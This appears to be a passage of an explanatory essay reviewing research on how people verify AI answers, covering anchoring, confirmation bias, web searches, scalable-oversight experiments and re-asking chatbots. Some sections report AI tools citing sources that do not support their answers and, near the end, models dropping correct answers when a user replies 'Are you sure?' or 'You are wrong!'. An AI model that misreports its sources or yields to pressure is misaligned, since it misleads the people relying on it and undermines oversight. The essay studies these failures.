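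Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that these people were making a mistake. In the standard task, people must decide whether a car that does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major breakdowns is an X or a Y. They are given one figure, such as that 65% of X cars do over 25 miles per gallon, and may look up one more. If they know nothing about Y cars, and any percentage is as likely as any other, their best guess is that 50% of Y cars do over 25 miles per gallon. The 65% figure alone then raises the probability that the car is an X from 0.50 to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.50), or about 0.57.

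The next figure is useful only if it could change their decision. A second figure about X might turn out very low, which would count heavily against X. A figure about Y can't be higher than 100%, so it is less able to overturn the first impression. Crupi and colleagues calculate that another figure about X raises the chance of a correct decision by about 8 percentage points, and a figure about Y by about 5. If the starting figure is 35%, a figure about Y helps more. In the experiments they reanalyse, most people asked about X when the starting figure was 65% and about Y when it was 35%, which matches the calculation.

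This defence depends on the user having no idea what the missing figure might be. Someone checking an AI answer can have some idea, because wrong answers often contain many correct details. Suppose Ruth assumes that only half of wrong answers would pass her weak check, when 70% would. One pass then raises her confidence in the answer from 0.75 to 0.85, when it should rise only to 0.80. If she treats three passes as independent, her confidence rises to 0.95. But if the three details match or fail together, it should still be 0.80.

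### When confirming is good enough

A weaker check can be the better choice when time is short. In the invented example, a user who accepts all 400 answers makes 300 correct decisions. Accepting only answers that pass the weak check adds 15 correct decisions, for a total of 315, and using the discriminating check instead adds 50, for a total of 350. But if the discriminating check takes ten times as long, the weak one adds three times as many correct decisions per minute. The discriminating check also rejects more right answers, 30 compared with 15.

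When errors are rare, even a good check may not change what the user should do. Suppose the AI is right 91% of the time, about the rate Oumi measured for Google's AI Overviews. An answer that fails the discriminating check still has about a 56% chance of being right. If the user can run only one check, and wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, it is better to accept the answer whatever the result. It would then make sense to skip the check or just glance at a source.

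This changes when the stakes are high. Suppose accepting a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could for someone asking which mushrooms are safe to eat. The user should then accept an answer only if the probability that it is right is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At the original 75% accuracy, the weak check is useless for this decision because a pass raises that probability only to 0.80. A pass on the discriminating check raises it to 0.93, which is just enough.

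People seem to choose better evidence when they imagine having more at stake. In *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*, Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010) gave 200 students a version of the car problem and let them choose any two of the four figures. When the decision was their own, such as which car to buy, 66% chose to compare the two cars on the same feature. When they only had to work out which car their sister owned, 44% did so with the options in one order and 28% with them in another. The difference between the last two groups suggests that some students simply took the figures listed first.

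Confirming is most dangerous when a wrong answer would pass the check as easily as a right one. Repeating such a check can make the user more confident without making the answer more likely to be right. Experiments have found that searching the web can raise people's confidence in wrong AI answers.

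## How seeing the AI's answer first shapes the check

Owen had read the chatbot's reply before he checked it, just as Ruth had, so seeing an answer first doesn't always lead to a weak check. It could still make a weak check more likely through anchoring, the pull of a first value on later judgements. This pull is strong in the laboratory, at about 0.83 standard deviations in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering 2,601 effect sizes.

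Most of those experiments record only people's final number, not what they looked at or thought about before giving it. Psychologists have several explanations of how people arrive at that number, and under one of them anchoring is a kind of positive testing.

### Why a first number sticks

In a typical experiment, people first compare something with a given number. They might say whether New York City's average temperature over the year is above or below 102 °F. Then they give their own estimate. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model explains the pull in three steps:

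1. The person tests whether the anchor is the true value.
2. They run a positive test, so they search their memory for things that would fit it, such as heatwaves.
3. Those memories now come to mind more easily than others, and the person builds the estimate from them.

Mussweiler and Strack reported four studies supporting the model in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). In a later experiment, people who had compared the price of an average car with a high number were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. If the model is right, an AI answer shapes how people search their memory before they look anything up. Thinking harder wouldn't help much. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger point out in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (2000) that the more thoroughly people test the anchor, the more evidence for it they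 are likely to produce.

The older explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is usually too close to where they began. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, write this as a formula. If each step has size *s* and takes time *p*, and the person takes at most *n* steps, the distance moved after time *t* is

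s × (t/p, rounded down) while t < n × p, and s × n after that.

Suppose an AI says a river is 2,000 km long. A user thinks this is too long and lowers the estimate by 200 km every two seconds, for at most three steps. After five seconds she has reached 1,600 km. From six seconds on she stays at 1,400 km, even if the river is only 1,100 km long. On this account, a hurried user ends up closer to the AI's number, and more time helps only until she stops adjusting.

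Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people and couldn't confirm it. In one study, 180 people estimated river lengths after seeing a hint that was twice or half the true value. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but the gap was not significantly larger for people with a two-minute limit. Those people didn't report feeling more hurried, though, which weakens the test. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model, but they still think some version of adjustment is the most promising idea.

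The best evidence for selective accessibility came from an experiment in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016). People compared New York's annual temperature with 102 °F or −4 °F, then estimated its winter or summer temperature. A third group made no comparison.

| Estimate | No anchor | After 102 °F | After −4 °F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
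| Winter temperature | 29.5 °F | 35.1 °F | 30.4 °F |
| Summer temperature | 82.7 °F | 81.5 °F | 78.4 °F |

The hot anchor raised the winter estimates but not the summer ones, and the cold anchor lowered the summer estimates but not the winter ones. If people had started from the anchor and adjusted too little, each anchor would have shifted both estimates. On the selective accessibility account, a hot anchor brings summer days to mind, and people estimating summer temperatures would have thought of those anyway.

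Bahník later produced evidence against the model himself. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people named an example from the category after the comparison, and their examples didn't lean towards the anchor. Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified, citing this paper and one by Harris and colleagues that failed to replicate a key result. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found larger effects when people had a second mental task. Its overall pattern fits adjustment, or explanations based on noise, better than selective accessibility. The eye-tracking study *Both insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility exist in the anchoring effect* argues for a mixture. Its participants answered sooner with an anchor and moved their eyes over the material more often, which is rare direct evidence that an anchor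 changes how people look as well as what they answer.

Anchoring is real, but the claim that it works through positive testing is doubtful. The experiments also use numbers, while "Surveyor 1" isn't on a scale that Ruth could have moved along, so it's unclear how much of this research applies to her. Researchers have to study people checking AI answers to find out whether an AI's answer changes how people check.

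### When the AI's answer becomes the hypothesis

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to verify numbers that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the numbers themselves. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants marked the number as correct or incorrect for each of ten tables. The last seven tables counted towards their score, and four of those came with a wrong number.

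How often people caught a wrong number depended on what was wrong with it:

- They caught 82% of numbers with a slip such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of numbers that were in the table but belonged to another year or type of emission.
- They caught only 31% of numbers that broke one of the rules in the instructions. One rule was that a figure must cover the whole company.

This is roughly what a confirming check would produce. Someone who looks for 533 in the table will notice if it's missing or, by reading the headings, if it's in the wrong column. But a number that the rules exclude can still be where the claim places it, so finding it there proves little. Difficulty also explains some of the gap. One table had a correct number, but recognising it as correct required understanding two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people got it right.

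Beck and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each number, but not where they looked. People spent about as long on wrong numbers (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds). Whether the first three numbers were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people handled the remaining seven. People who had said in a survey a week earlier that they disliked AI and automation caught more wrong numbers and rejected more right ones. They scored better overall, but more than half of the scored numbers were wrong, and the same suspicion would help less with an AI that is right nine times in ten.

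Everyone in this study saw the AI's number first, so it can't show what people would have done without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compares people who could get an AI's answer with people who couldn't. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. To make the advice wrong, they chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

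| Study | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Study 4 the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the result was much the same. Among unpaid participants, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Payment helped a little in Study 2, where it reduced requests for advice from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9 and raised correct answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%.

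Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone used to chatbots that usually get facts right had good reason to think that a definite answer about a turtle was probably correct. The researchers also suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply, but higher confidence explains their figures at least as well. When people are paid for accuracy, answering is worthwhile if they are more than 50% sure. Average confidence in the paid groups of Study 2 was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. Taking these averages literally and ignoring the spread around them, people with AI should have expected to gain about 5 cents per question by answering, and people without it should have expected to lose money. People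 without AI still answered 79% of the time, so if anything they had the lower threshold.

These experiments show that people's final answers changed, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere. People who rejected the AI's advice may have searched the web, asked another model or remembered the film. How much accuracy people lost also depends on the AI. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on most of the six questions, though all three failed on the hardest.

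### Judging before the AI's answer appears

An obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of this on a task that border guards do, judging whether two photographs show the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict alongside each pair of faces in half of the trials. In the other half, they had to press a key to see it, and they did so for only 27% of the pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the advice more when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

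A second experiment comes closer to measuring search. Its 77 participants always saw the verdict, but in some trials they saw the AI's similarity score for the two faces only if they asked for it. They asked on 12% of the pairs where the verdict was right and 20% of the pairs where it was wrong, so they did look further when there was more reason to. But the score came from the same AI, so it wasn't much of an independent check, and asking for it didn't significantly improve their decisions when the verdict was wrong.

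In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, after which they could change their minds. For other pairs the verdict appeared at once. Here are the errors per 1,000 pairs, of which the AI got 75 wrong:

| | Verdict shown at once | Own judgement first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person wrong, AI right | 56 | 40 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 21 | 28 |
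| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total errors wasn't significant, but, surprisingly, judging first led to more agreement with wrong verdicts. In 19 of the 28 cases, the person had already made the AI's mistake on their own. The AI's verdict matched theirs, so it wasn't shown, and nothing prompted them to look again. In the other nine, the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

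Judging first does make people's own judgement a useful check on the AI. Their unaided judgement matched the AI's 89.4% of the time when the AI was right and 25.6% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so the check is fairly discriminating. A match raises the probability that the AI is right from 92.5% to about 98%, and a mismatch lowers it to about 64%, so when the two disagreed, the AI was still more likely to be right than the person.

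People who saw a contradiction did better than if they had always sided with the AI or always with themselves. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They may have told the two cases apart by looking at the faces again or by how sure they had been at the start. Kokje and colleagues asked about confidence only after the second decision and didn't track where people looked, so we can't tell which.

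Time also affects how closely people follow the AI. *What's the Difference?* describes a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, done before chatbots were in wide use. People who had 25 seconds to make a decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had ten. This is consistent with insufficient adjustment from the AI's answer, but people might equally have used the extra time to examine the case.

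### When the AI agrees with what the checker already thought

The people in Kokje's last experiment had a view before they saw the AI's answer. Many real users do too, such as a patient who already suspects an allergy or a doctor who has already looked at the scan. For them, the AI's answer is evidence about their own hypothesis.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated again, this time with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. For final estimates that were wrong, the researchers calculated how much weight the experts had given to the AI's number and to their own earlier one. When the AI's number was within 15 percentage points of their own and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's number and 0.25 for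 their own. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation, and count it as confirmation bias. The comparison is less solid than it looks, because it rests on 78 estimates in one group and 139 in the other, and when two numbers are close together it's hard to tell which one a person followed. The AI failed to correct these errors but didn't cause them, since the experts had already made them on their own two weeks before. People also felt surer when the AI's number was close to their own (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24 when it was further away). A ten-second timer made experts rely on the AI more overall, but made its agreement with their earlier estimate matter less.

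In the self-diagnosis experiment of *What's the Difference?*, 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis that agreed with theirs in half of the cases and contradicted it in the other half, whatever they had picked. People changed their diagnosis after 45.7% of contradictions and 1.2% of agreements. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale after agreement, but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. People took 6.0 seconds on average to make their final choice after a contradiction and 2.7 after agreement.

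The paper treats the lopsided confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, because a fair-minded person would lose about as much confidence from a contradiction as they gain from agreement. That doesn't follow if the person can switch diagnoses. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives the other two 20% each, and thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other options. If the AI agrees, they should become 92% sure. If it names another diagnosis, they should switch to that one and be 67% sure of it. Their confidence in their chosen diagnosis rises in both cases, but much more after agreement.

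The participants who switched diagnoses reported slightly higher confidence than before (+0.24), while those who kept theirs reported lower confidence (−0.36). A drop that small could be a sign of bias, but the participants who kept their diagnosis may also have trusted the AI least, which would have given them less reason to change their minds.

Other research suggests that people do hold on to their own views too much when advice is good. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) found that decision-makers gave too much weight to their own judgement even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when they had the best advisers.

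The pathology and self-diagnosis experiments recorded final answers, confidence and, for the diagnoses, a few seconds of decision time, but neither measured how people searched for evidence. People decided faster when the AI agreed with them, which is consistent with their stopping once it confirms their answer. How much harm that does depends on how often the person and the AI make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which doctors used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

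## Checking against web sources

A web search can turn up facts the user doesn't have. But anyone who looks for support on the web will usually find some, as Ruth did with the Surveyor answer, so a search protects the user only if it can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat, Nyachhyon and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, gave people plenty of time to check. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and participants worked through it in four steps:

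1. They said how probable they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and adjusted the probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 questions right. In step 2, about half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

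| What people had | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and web research | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer, for comparison | 75% |

The participants who saw GPT-4's answers spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, if everyone used the full 20 minutes. They would have scored about the same if they had accepted every answer.

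This could happen even if they researched well. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, a person's own research is right 73% of the time, and the errors are independent. The two will agree on about 62% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right 89% of the time. When they disagree, GPT-4 is right about 53% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Whichever one the person follows, they will end up at about 75%, unless they can tell when their own evidence is especially strong. The research should instead make their confidence more accurate, so that they are very sure when the two agree and unsure when they don't.

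Recchia and colleagues found that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. They did have some sense of which answers to trust, because their odds on GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. The typical probability they gave to the correct answer also rose, from about 54% at the start to 79% at the end (76% for those with the research questions). But someone who became surer of all GPT-4's answers would also have improved on this measure, since three quarters of them were right.

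The rise in confidence in wrong answers is a bad sign, because people who start with the right odds and know how often right and wrong answers pass their checks will, on average, become less sure of the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who starts out 75% sure of an answer should become 80% sure if they find no contradiction and 33% sure if they find one. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should fall from 75% to 66%. The participants' confidence rose instead, so they either overrated the evidence they found or had been too doubtful of GPT-4 before the research.

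### Why the research questions didn't help

The researchers asked GPT-4 to write six questions that a person could answer by searching the internet to help check whether its argument was accurate, and to rate how important each question was. In one example from Recchia and colleagues, people had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differ by only one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4's two high-priority questions were about what these words mean, and the answers could show which translation is correct. Another question was whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both translations start with those words, so looking them up can confirm a claim in GPT-4's reply but can't help anyone choose between the translations.

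Experts reviewed the six questions for each of the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong. They judged that 28 of the 72 questions (39%) were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, including 10 of 18 for surgery but only 4 of 18 for Lojban. Every wrong answer had at least one useful question, but four had only one, and a participant who picked three of the six at random would have had an even chance of including it. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

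The research questions may even have done some harm. Participants who had them raised their confidence as much as the others did when GPT-4 was wrong, but less when it was right. In the first wave, with 67 people, participants with the questions were slightly less accurate than those without (72% against 74%). In the second wave, with 39 people, there was no significant difference.

In the first wave, people who ran out of ideas before the 20 minutes were up had to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer, much as Ruth did. For the second wave, the researchers dropped this instruction and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose in both waves, so neither the instruction nor a lack of incentive can fully explain the increase.

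### Why people became surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. Some participants' comments fit this. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Another checked whether their research matched GPT-4's claims, reasoning that a mismatch could reveal a wrong answer.

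A third participant didn't understand the legal question and went with GPT-4 because AI is usually right. That is a reasonable choice for someone who can't judge the evidence, not confirmation bias.

The subjects may have been too hard. A person with no legal training might read a page that contradicts the answer and not notice. But two of the ten people who worked without GPT-4 got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 who saw its answers, so it was possible to find and understand the evidence. Two others who worked without GPT-4 got only 24 and 28. Scores varied much less among the people who saw GPT-4's answers, as if those answers had helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest. But ten people is a very small group, and the researchers didn't assign them to it at random. Difficulty also doesn't explain the rise in confidence very well, since people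 who can't make sense of what they read should stay about as unsure as they were.

The poor research questions can't explain it either, because confidence in wrong answers rose just as much among people who never saw them.

It's harder to rule out that the sources themselves misled people. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them online, which left participants with more general pages. One participant wrongly decided that a piece of evidence was admissible because it met several exceptions to the rule against hearsay, or second-hand testimony, though the exceptions may well have been real.

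Web searches misled people even before anyone used them to check chatbot answers. Aslett, Sanderson, Godel and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on false and misleading news articles. According to Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, searching online raised the probability that people rated such articles as true by 18 to 22%. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

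Recchia and colleagues' results fit a mixture of these causes. Participants probably gave too much weight to matching details, but some of the matching pages may have been convincing evidence for the wrong answer. To separate the two, we would need to know what people searched for. The researchers recorded everyone's screen, but they don't report how often people searched for support and how often they searched for a contradiction.

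### Searching in the direction of a belief

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined the words people typed. In one of their 21 studies, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics and wrote a search query for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated every query on a seven-point scale, for example from "more related to health risks" to "more related to health benefits". The researchers counted any query not rated at the midpoint as directional.

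In six further studies, the researchers told people which query to use. Half searched Google for something like "nuclear energy is good" and half for "nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone rated their beliefs.

| Topic | Directional queries | Correlation between belief and query | Effect of the assigned query on beliefs (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
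| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most people wrote neutral queries, and the link between beliefs and queries was weak. Directional queries did make a large difference to people's beliefs, through the results they brought up rather than their wording. When the researchers showed people identical search results but told them the results came from different queries, their beliefs didn't differ.

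In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Their queries leaned towards what they already believed (a correlation of 0.34), but only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm it. Leaving those people out hardly changed the result. A directional query is a positive test that seldom turns up contrary evidence, because search engines look for pages relevant to the query. A search for the benefits of caffeine will bring up pages about its benefits however large the risks are, so finding them is weak evidence that caffeine is good for you.

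The direction of a query can also affect people's views when a chatbot answers it. People who read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation in their views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, although the replies also mentioned the other side. Query direction can affect decisions too. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

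The wording of queries explains only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In a study of 751 people, half searched for information about caffeine in their own words and half had to use the query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a person whose belief started one point higher on the scale ended up 0.64 points higher, compared with 0.55 among those who used the broad query. The direction of people's own queries accounted for about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%.

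Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to reduce the effect:

- They asked some people to do a second search. Final beliefs were no less tied to the original ones than after a single search.
- They asked people to consider, before searching, how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query. This cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. The researchers call this insufficient, but it's a big change for one question.
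- They built a search engine that quietly replaced or mixed people's results with those of a broader query. People who saw the broader results ended up with different beliefs from those who saw the results of their own query. The average rating of how thinking abilities change with age, for example, went from 3.28 to 3.88, where higher means more positive.
- They gave 793 people one of two chatbots, which had instructions to give either the most relevant answer or a balanced one. The balanced chatbot changed beliefs about ageing by a similar amount, from 3.40 to 3.98.

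People found the broader results and replies just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. In these studies, changing what the system returned worked without effort from the user, while asking people to search again had no effect.

However, the studies mostly used questions of opinion or prediction, so they can't show that broader results made people's beliefs more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can expose people to misinformation, and may only add clutter when someone wants a specific fact.

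Their participants were researching topics rather than checking an AI's answer, but an answer can also influence what someone searches for. Someone who has just read that Surveyor 1 was first may type "Surveyor 1 first soft landing". A person who hadn't seen the reply could only type something like "first soft landing on the Moon", which could also lead to Luna 9. Copying the user's original question into the search box, instead of a claim from the reply, takes no extra effort.

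### Who looks outside the chatbot

All of this assumes that people search at all. *Query smarter, trust better?* (Elsweiler, Ateia, Bink and colleagues, 2025) examined how people verify news. According to Yazan and colleagues, it found that people tend not to check results that confirm what they already believe. A user who already suspects that Surveyor 1 was first may therefore accept an AI answer that agrees, without searching.

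Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, and the researchers arranged for three of these answers to be right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button that opened Google results, or use any other source.

Most people either visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). The main predictor of checking was how much they trusted chatbots, with less trusting people checking more. They were also more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely to check when the chatbot was actually wrong. Checking only the answers that seem doubtful relies on doubt being a good guide to errors, and for these people it was a poor one. Thinking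 a question was too hard for the chatbot made them more accurate when it was wrong, but much less accurate when it was right.

Visiting more of these websites didn't predict accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the chatbot sometimes answered Asian elephants. The elephant study came out in 2006 and became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who searched for elephants and mirrors could easily have found a page supporting the chatbot's answer. Comparing the dates of the two studies would have exposed the error, as it does for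 Surveyor 1.

The most common reason participants gave for choosing an answer was that several sources agreed. But on these questions, many sources contain the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues think people also settled for a single source that agreed with the chatbot. The log isn't enough to confirm this, because it contains the addresses people visited but not what they read there or in what order they weighed it.

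Visiting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking a chatbot against another AI, but their analysis gives reason to doubt that this helps. People who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. This suggests that the higher accuracy reflects differences between people and not a benefit of the check. The association was also significant only when the chatbot was right, so consulting another AI may have reassured people about correct answers without helping them catch wrong ones.

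The chatbot used emojis and enthusiastic language with half of the participants. These participants were more likely to agree with its wrong answers, but no less likely to check them.

The results may not apply to everyone, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Web searching does sometimes help. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with an AI and could consult other sources. Those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate, though overall, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

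### Scholars and their sources

Academic researchers ought to be good at checking AI answers against sources, since they evaluate sources for a living. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, a study from City St George's, University of London, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them use AI tools for research tasks they had already planned to do. The participants shared their screens and thought aloud for half an hour, then answered interview questions. The team told them only afterwards that the study was about verification, so as not to influence them.

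Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that the tools themselves made checking harder. Participants often couldn't tell which sources an answer drew on, and answers didn't always match the sources they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, and ChatGPT sometimes gave none. Nobody who used Gemini tried its double-check function. The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common these problems are.

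When participants did check sources, the team distinguished between checking that a source was authentic and checking that it was authoritative. An AI can cite a real paper by a respected expert and still misreport it, so a citation can pass both checks even though the claim it is cited for is false. To catch this, the user has to open the source and read the relevant part, which people seem to do rarely. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave links with its answers, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited were ones it had linked to.

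Reading the cited page will show whether the AI misreported it. To catch a mistake that the AI took from the page, the user needs another source that doesn't depend on that page.

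## Checking by questioning the AI

The chatbot itself is the easiest source to consult about its answer, but also the least independent, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer is still there when the user asks about it.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they spot hallucinations, the false or invented statements that models present as fact. Slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments described judging the answer on its face, for example noticing that it was illogical or gave no sources. The other 46% described verifying it. Of these, 70% involved something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code, and 30% (only about 13 comments) involved going back to the same model. These students repeated the question to see whether the answer changed, asked for more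 detail, or asked where the information came from or how confident the model was.

Chat logs show how often people question a model, but not how often they check its answers elsewhere. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to label 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to something checkable. In 28.7% of them, the user either asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?", "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. A few conversations contained a large share of these messages. After asking for evidence or confirmation, users accepted the model's next reply 44% of the time, asked again 22% of the time and disputed it 17% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they moved on to something else.

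Users have good reason to ask for sources. In the same logs, about a third of the replies appeared to refer to research, reports or experts, although a spot check suggested that a third of these had been misidentified. Only 1.3% of the replies contained a web address, at least in the saved records.

### "Are you sure?"

One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time they re-ask a question, the model is probably guessing. Whether this works depends on how often wrong answers change and right ones stay the same.

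Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, sent scripted follow-up messages to several small open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then asked it to answer again, and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. It corrected none of the 81 wrong answers, repeating 67 of them exactly, and changed five right answers to wrong ones. Re-asking was therefore a very weak check, since the answers that survived it were right about 63% of the time (114 out of 181), compared with 60% before.

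Starting a new conversation didn't correct any of the wrong answers either, but Tran had set the models to always choose the most probable word, which makes them repeat the same answers. Commercial chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so the student's method may work better with them. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that generating several answers separately and taking the most common one improved accuracy on maths and common-sense questions. This can't help much when the model has learned the mistake, because it will give the same wrong answer most of the time.

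Expressing doubt makes models change their answers more often, but not always for the better. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, with "You are wrong!" The models were recent in early 2026, but newer ones have since replaced several of them.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
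| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

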